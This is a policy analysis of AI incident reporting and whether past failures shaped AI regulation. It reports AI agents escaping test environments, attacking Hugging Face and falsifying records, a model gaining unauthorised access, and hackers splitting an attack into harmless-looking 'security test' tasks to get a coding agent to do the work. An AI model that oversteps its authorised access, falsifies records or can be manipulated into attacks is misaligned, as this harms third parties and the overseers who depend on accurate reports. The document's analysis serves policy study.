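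Within a day of the visa case, on 9 October, the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," said its leaders, who said Anthropic's disclosure had prompted the announcement. They did not define an incident or name a penalty. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

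NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices the day after that appointment and called them voluntary. The task force's scope is somewhat different, because it also covers hacks and users who trick a model into breaking its rules. But a developer whose agent ends up on a government website could reasonably be unsure whether reporting the event is required or only advised. Without a statute or a stated penalty, the October announcement works mainly as political pressure.

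### Candour and liability

One company's incident report can help another find a problem of its own. TWA's pilots needed such a report from United in 1974 but did not get one. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had compromised systems at three organisations. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

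A useful report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. Companies therefore have a reason to say little. Congressman Casar (2026) complained that when he asked Anthropic about its July disclosures, the company did not release the logs or say how often in the past year its models had acted outside their authorised containers, the restricted environments they run in.

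A small fine for failing to report does little to reduce a company's incentive to stay silent. Suppose that reporting a failure would cost a company $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that there is a 30% chance of the failure coming out anyway at the same cost. Staying silent would then cost $6 million on average, plus 30% of any fine for failing to report. California's maximum fine of $1 million would add only $300,000. The fine would have to exceed about $47 million before reporting became cheaper. A regulator that can take a product off the market has a stronger threat. Cruise, for example, lost its driverless permits partly for not disclosing what its car had done.

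In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes mandatory incident reporting for developers of frontier models. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a structured argument that it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws. If a user showed that it could, the developer would have to report this even if no attack had occurred. The agency could then investigate the cause and order other developers to correct the same weakness.

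Ortega's proposal would capture near misses, as the rules for nuclear power and aviation do. But developers would write the claims themselves, and a vague claim is hard to weaken. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would not have applied in the visa case, where the model was still being tested. It does little to reduce the harm a candid report does to the company, which is the reason for writing a vague one.

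Researchers at GovAI, a think tank, have recommended extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. Regulators can promise not to punish the person who reports, as the FAA does in aviation. Lawmakers can also limit how others use a report. In the United States, people who sue over a plane crash cannot use the safety board's conclusions about its cause as evidence, though they can use the facts its investigators collected. California's secrecy rule offers less protection, because a court may still be able to obtain a report that is withheld from the public.

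Immunity would be harder to justify for an AI company than for a pilot. A pilot's mistake usually endangers the pilot too, while a company's careless test may endanger only other people. Removing names also hides the source of a report much better among hundreds of thousands of pilots than among a handful of frontier developers, whose rivals could often guess which one filed it. And victims need to know what happened; Philadelphia's police criticised having to wait about two months to learn that their tip was false.

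A better compromise would protect reports of failures that stayed inside the company. Once an agent had reached anyone else, the company would have to give prompt notice and would receive no immunity. Aviation rules similarly exclude accidents from protection. Under the compromise, Anthropic would have had to tell the State Department promptly about the visa forms. Nobody was harmed, but the department might have had to search for other false applications. Companies would still be tempted to describe incidents as internal, so investigators would need access to the logs.

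Engineers who see something go wrong could also report it in confidence, much as pilots do. California protects employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of its law. EU law protects people who report violations of the AI Act, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. But if an engineer saw a model submit a form to the wrong website, that might be neither a catastrophic danger nor a violation. NASA accepts reports of mistakes that broke no rule and hurt nobody, and a similar office for AI would need to do the same.

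## Whether the failures caused the frameworks, and whether the frameworks would have prevented them

People often explain AI rules as answers to earlier failures. Written out as an argument, the usual story has four steps:

1. A failure shows a system's designers something they did not know.
2. Rule-makers learn of it.
3. They change the rules because of it.
4. The new rules fit the failure, so they would prevent another like it.

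Any of these steps can be false even if the others are true. Legislators may know about a failure and still pass a law for unrelated reasons, or they may pass a law because of a failure that the law could not have prevented.

### Accidents and rules in older industries

The best evidence that failures lead to regulation comes from older technologies. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) reviews how accidents shaped the rules for cars, aircraft, oil platforms and chemical plants. In 1988, a leak on the Piper Alpha oil platform led to an explosion and fire that killed 167 people. Britain then moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department, which also wanted to keep production high, to its safety regulator, and required a risk analysis for every installation. A 1976 dioxin release in Seveso, Italy, prompted European lawmakers to pass the chemical-safety directive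 named after the town.

Some of these lessons took decades to put into practice. The International Civil Aviation Organization based its language tests for pilots and controllers on seven accidents between 1976 and 2001, which killed 1,460 people. It gave countries until March 2011 to comply, 35 years after the first of those accidents. Lupo also chose industries with well-known reforms, so his examples show that accidents can produce rules but not how often they do.

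He was more cautious about AI. He thought it "plausible" that the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score, helped put criminal risk assessment on the European Commission's high-risk list, but wrote that his paper could not measure such influence. He found that the list matched incident databases only loosely. It omitted autonomous vehicles, which made up almost 9% of the cases in the AI Incident Database, but included court software, although the justice sector accounted for only 11 incidents in the AIAAIC repository.

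The absence of cars proves little, because EU vehicle-approval law covers them separately. The court software is better evidence that the Commission considered more than the number of past failures. The Commission probably also considered how much a wrong decision could harm a defendant.

Earlier drafters seem to have paid even less attention to incidents. Lupo examined 108 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that none provided for a structured way to collect and analyse incidents. Only two dealt with public administration, although government had more incidents in the AIAAIC repository than any other sector except technology.

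### Who already knew

The organisation responsible for a failure often already knew of the problem. Australian government lawyers doubted the legality of income averaging before Robodebt began. Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, but its engineers had not programmed the car to account for them. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission weeks before other agents attacked Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said the breach felt like a big warning shot from outside, but "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while."

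The Therac-25 fits the usual story better. The manufacturer's engineers did not know about the fault that killed patients in Texas until a hospital physicist showed them how to reproduce it.

Outsiders learned more from most of these failures than designers did. This still matters, because managers who overrule their own lawyers find it harder to ignore a court or a newspaper. If someone inside an organization already knows about a danger, legislators can achieve more by protecting that person or requiring disclosure than by ordering another study.

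Legislators can learn only from the failures they hear about. At the Senate hearing on AI agents in September 2026, Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that policymakers did not know the full scale of the problem because companies might never report many incidents publicly, according to Liu.

### Focusing events

Political scientists have studied why some disasters lead to new laws and others do not. In 1984 John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. In his theory, policy changes when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a solution ready and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest greater harm to come, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same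 time.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. Interest groups then often try to widen or contain that debate. But attention does not always produce a law. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act, with American school shootings, which get enormous attention but seldom change policy. It adds that single events tend not to create an opportunity for change, which more often comes from repeated experience. A new law also does not prove that anyone learned from the disaster, since legislators may only give more money to existing programmes.

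The theory helps to explain why Robodebt lasted so long. The debt letters arrived over several years, one household at a time, so people did not all discover the harm at once. The Tempe crash and the Hugging Face breach were sudden, and the public heard about them within days. But the theory is easy to apply in hindsight. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much effect an event will have.

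### When a crisis brings governments together

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, asked when a crisis leads to international coordination. They identified four conditions: people see the event as a shared crisis, someone with accepted authority can act quickly, suitable institutions already exist, and the main players have similar interests. They based these on three cases:

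- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** met all four conditions. Every large economy suffered at once, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already there to respond. Governments agreed on stricter capital rules for banks and created the Financial Stability Board.
- **WannaCry**, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but there was little international change because no international body had the authority to lead it.
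- **COVID-19** killed millions of people, yet governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and produced little lasting machinery for similar threats.

Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, and the researchers already knew how the cases had turned out when they chose them. They also claim that lasting international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone. Exceptions include the 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had stationed one there.

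Still, the response to the Hugging Face breach fits their conditions. One American company's agents had attacked another company's servers, so most governments had lost nothing, and no international body could take charge. The European Commission could at least send formal questions, because it already had an AI Office with legal powers.

### Other explanations for the rules

Much of the EU AI Act can be explained without any AI failure, because its drafters adapted existing product-safety law. Under a framework the EU adopted in 2008, a company that makes toys or lifts must assess each product's risks, document its design, show that it meets legal requirements and attach a CE mark before selling it. The AI Act applies nearly the same procedure to high-risk systems, and its preamble cites the 2008 framework. The Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are two, ten or fifteen days,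 depending on what happened. These are the same as those in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, and nothing about the Tempe crash or the Dutch benefits scandal would have led a drafter to them.

Product-safety law has its own history of failures, however. When the Commission proposed the medical-device regulation in 2012, it cited the scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. AI law has therefore inherited some lessons from accidents unrelated to AI, which supports Lupo's general argument about technology but weakens the claim that AI failures produced the AI Act.

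A second motive was to set the standard for the rest of the world. When the Commission published its proposed AI law in 2021, Margrethe Vestager said that the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms". Wilkinson and colleagues judge that other countries have not followed Europe's lead on AI as they did on some earlier rules, but the ambition could still have motivated the law. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she took office as Commission president and 18 months before the Dutch government resigned, so the resignation cannot have caused her promise. COMPAS and *Gender Shades*, both well known by 2019, could have influenced it.

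Lobbying explains what the rules leave out better than it explains why they exist. Wilkinson and colleagues report that France and Germany, fearing for their competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the EU's requirements for the models behind chatbots. They also cite an estimate that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025, though this figure does not show what the spending achieved.

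Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the final version, which he said lets companies hide such events (Booth). Bores was defending his own bill, but the governor did replace most of it.

Experts also persuaded officials to act before any harm had occurred, most clearly in the rules on catastrophic risk. A much older example is the restriction on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. It originated in France's data-protection law of 1978, almost four decades before Robodebt. France passed that law in response to a potential harm, after a newspaper revealed a government plan to link its files on citizens. The law barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. A 1995 EU directive extended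 the rule to other important decisions, and the GDPR adopted it.

These explanations are compatible, and one way to weigh them is to ask whether a rule would exist if the failure had never happened. The EU would probably have regulated high-risk AI without the Dutch scandal, but it might not have required an assessment of fundamental rights. It probably would not have banned nudification tools in 2026 without the Grok images. Most of the documented links are similarly narrow, connecting a failure to one article, one permit or one state's guidance. A scandal gives legislators a reason to add a clause to a bill they are already working on, which is much easier than starting a new one.

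### Why espionage in 2025 had less effect than the breach in 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers told the agent that it was doing security tests and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The agent sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

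The policy response was small. Senator Chris Murphy called for regulation, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was "being played" by people who wanted to capture the regulators. Members of a House committee questioned Anthropic in December. That month President Trump signed an order meant to prevent states from regulating AI.

After the Hugging Face breach, senators from both parties separately demanded information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). House Democrats questioned OpenAI and Anthropic (The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*). *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) recommends that Congress examine systemic failures with regulation in mind.

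One difference is that the espionage had human culprits. Officials already knew to respond to foreign spies by blaming the country behind them and defending the networks. Nobody had ordered the attack on Hugging Face, so attention turned to the company that had built and tested the agents.

The timing also differed. Anthropic detected the spying in September and announced it two months later without naming the victims. Hugging Face reported its own breach within days, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days after that. By then officials had heard more warnings. In April, for example, Anthropic had disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. A researcher discovered this when the model emailed him while he was in a park (Booth).

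The lack of a human culprit probably mattered most, because it left the developer as the obvious party to regulate. But the two cases differ in too many ways to settle the question. The responses to them also differed mainly in how much attention each case received, since the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced after the breach, was still in committee in late November.

### The case against waiting for a warning shot

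Some supporters of stricter rules expect governments to adopt them eventually after a warning shot, a failure serious enough to alarm governments but short of catastrophe. Relying on one is risky because nobody can choose how severe the first serious failure will be. Even a moderate failure hurts people, and those who don't already support stricter rules may not accept it as a warning. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, critics could reasonably blame a badly run test.

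The opportunity to act is also short, and legislators who have not prepared must improvise. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparation. Their example is an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. American negotiators had a full draft ready years before countries were willing to adopt it at Kigali in 2016. For AI, the researchers propose draft treaty clauses that governments could combine as needed, agreed limits on unacceptable risks, and a formal emergency role for government AI safety institutes.

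Rules written before a failure may target the wrong danger. The AI Kill Switch Act, which its sponsors had drafted before the breach became public, exempted the kind of testing in which the breach began. It therefore makes sense to build institutions and reporting channels early, before anyone is hurt, and to leave some details until there is more evidence, although this takes much more work than waiting.

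### Today's rules applied to three past failures

Suppose that the Tempe crash, the Dutch benefits scandal and the Hugging Face breach happened again under the rules that lawmakers have now adopted.

| Failure | Closest duties | Who must act | Applies from | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash, 2018 | Report the crash to federal regulators within five days | Uber | Already applies | None before the crash |
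| Dutch benefits risk model, from 2013 | Check the data for bias; assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | The tax authority | December 2027, possibly later for older systems | Could remove the nationality question but not the harsh repayment rule |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Manage risks from internal use under California law; report serious cyberattacks under the EU code | OpenAI | January 2026 in California; August 2025 in the EU | Both applied at the time, but the breach still happened |

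The federal reporting order would not have saved Elaine Herzberg, because it applies only after a crash. Reports of earlier crashes might have helped, but probably not much. Investigators counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car, so regulators would have learned little about how the software handled pedestrians.

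Arizona's 2021 law on autonomous vehicles requires a safety statement only for cars that operate without a human driver, and Uber's car had an operator at the wheel. Pennsylvania's guidance on staffing test cars is more relevant. A second person in the car might well have seen Herzberg, but the guidance is voluntary, accepts extra training in place of a second person, and does not apply in Arizona.

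The Dutch tax authority would have more duties, because the EU AI Act would treat it as both the provider and the user if it built such a model for its own use. It would have to look for bias in the data and assess the model's effects on people before using it. A system in a listed use always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, so officials would find it harder to avoid these duties by arguing that the model only selected files for checking and did not decide anyone's eligibility. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, so the authority could avoid these duties for years if the model was already in use.

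An honest assessment would probably have caught the question about Dutch citizenship. But the tax authority would have written the assessment itself, and it had already kept data on second nationalities for years after it should have deleted them. The assessment also would not have changed the all-or-nothing repayment rule. Officials might have investigated fewer parents of foreign descent, but they could still have ordered those they did investigate to repay everything.

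OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after some of the most relevant rules had taken effect. The frameworks California requires must cover catastrophic risks from models used internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. To punish the company, the state would have to show that it had broken its own framework or another part of the law, so a vague framework would protect OpenAI.

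California's duty to report incidents probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A single injury from loss of control would have been enough to trigger it, although Booth puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. There is a better case that the clause on deceptive models applied, since some agents falsified records. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but the exclusion may not cover OpenAI's test, which was designed to provoke hacking. The state would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

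In Europe, the code of practice that OpenAI signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a covered model. The EU AI Act also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which is closer to prevention. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was never put on the market. The Commission could not fine providers until 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Congress could close much of this gap in the United States by requiring independent checks of the systems that contain and monitor agents during tests, before the tests begin.

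### A study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tried to measure whether such duties work in practice. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to the governance of deployed systems. After they removed malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, 480 incidents remained.

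A program then searched news reports and database entries for signs that someone had carried out duties in the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR. For example, it counted words about recalls or shutdowns as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system.

| What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release, as in the EU AI Act | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
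| Formal reporting of a serious incident | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which they applied the duty |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | Evidence in 57.5% of incidents |
| A data-protection impact assessment | Evidence in 0.4% of incidents |
| Discovery of the failure by internal monitoring | 24 incidents, or 5.0% |

These figures do not show how often companies broke the law. A journalist covering a chatbot's bad advice rarely asks whether the developer completed an impact assessment, so the developer may have completed one that the article doesn't mention. Many of the incidents also happened before the duties existed. The EU AI Act became law only in 2024, and its monitoring duty for high-risk systems still does not apply. The researchers nevertheless assessed all 480 incidents against that duty, although they found that the GDPR applied to only 219.

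Mumtaz and colleagues' most striking comparison is also circular. They classified 87.5% of the incidents detected by internal monitoring (21 of 24) as at least partly compliant with the EU's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest (about 24 of 456). But their program used the method of detection as one sign of compliance, so incidents found by internal monitoring were more likely to be classified as compliant. They acknowledge that well-run companies may be more likely to have monitoring, and that the database misses problems that companies find and fix quietly, but these caveats don't address the circularity.

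The paper's conclusion also states that more than 93% of incidents lacked basic safeguards such as monitoring and response plans. This figure appears to be the average of six rates, four of which are below 93%, rather than the share of incidents that lacked all of those safeguards.

The study gives better evidence about what the public can see. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered most of the failures in the sample, and companies withdrew systems after harm much more often than they left any public sign of having monitored them beforehand. This gives regulators a reason to check whether companies are monitoring their systems, without waiting for them to report what they find.

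An incident database can't show how many accidents a rule prevented, because prevented accidents are never recorded. To estimate that number, researchers would have to compare similar systems that are and aren't subject to the rule. The EU's high-risk rules may make such a comparison possible after December 2027, if regulators start collecting records from both groups before then.
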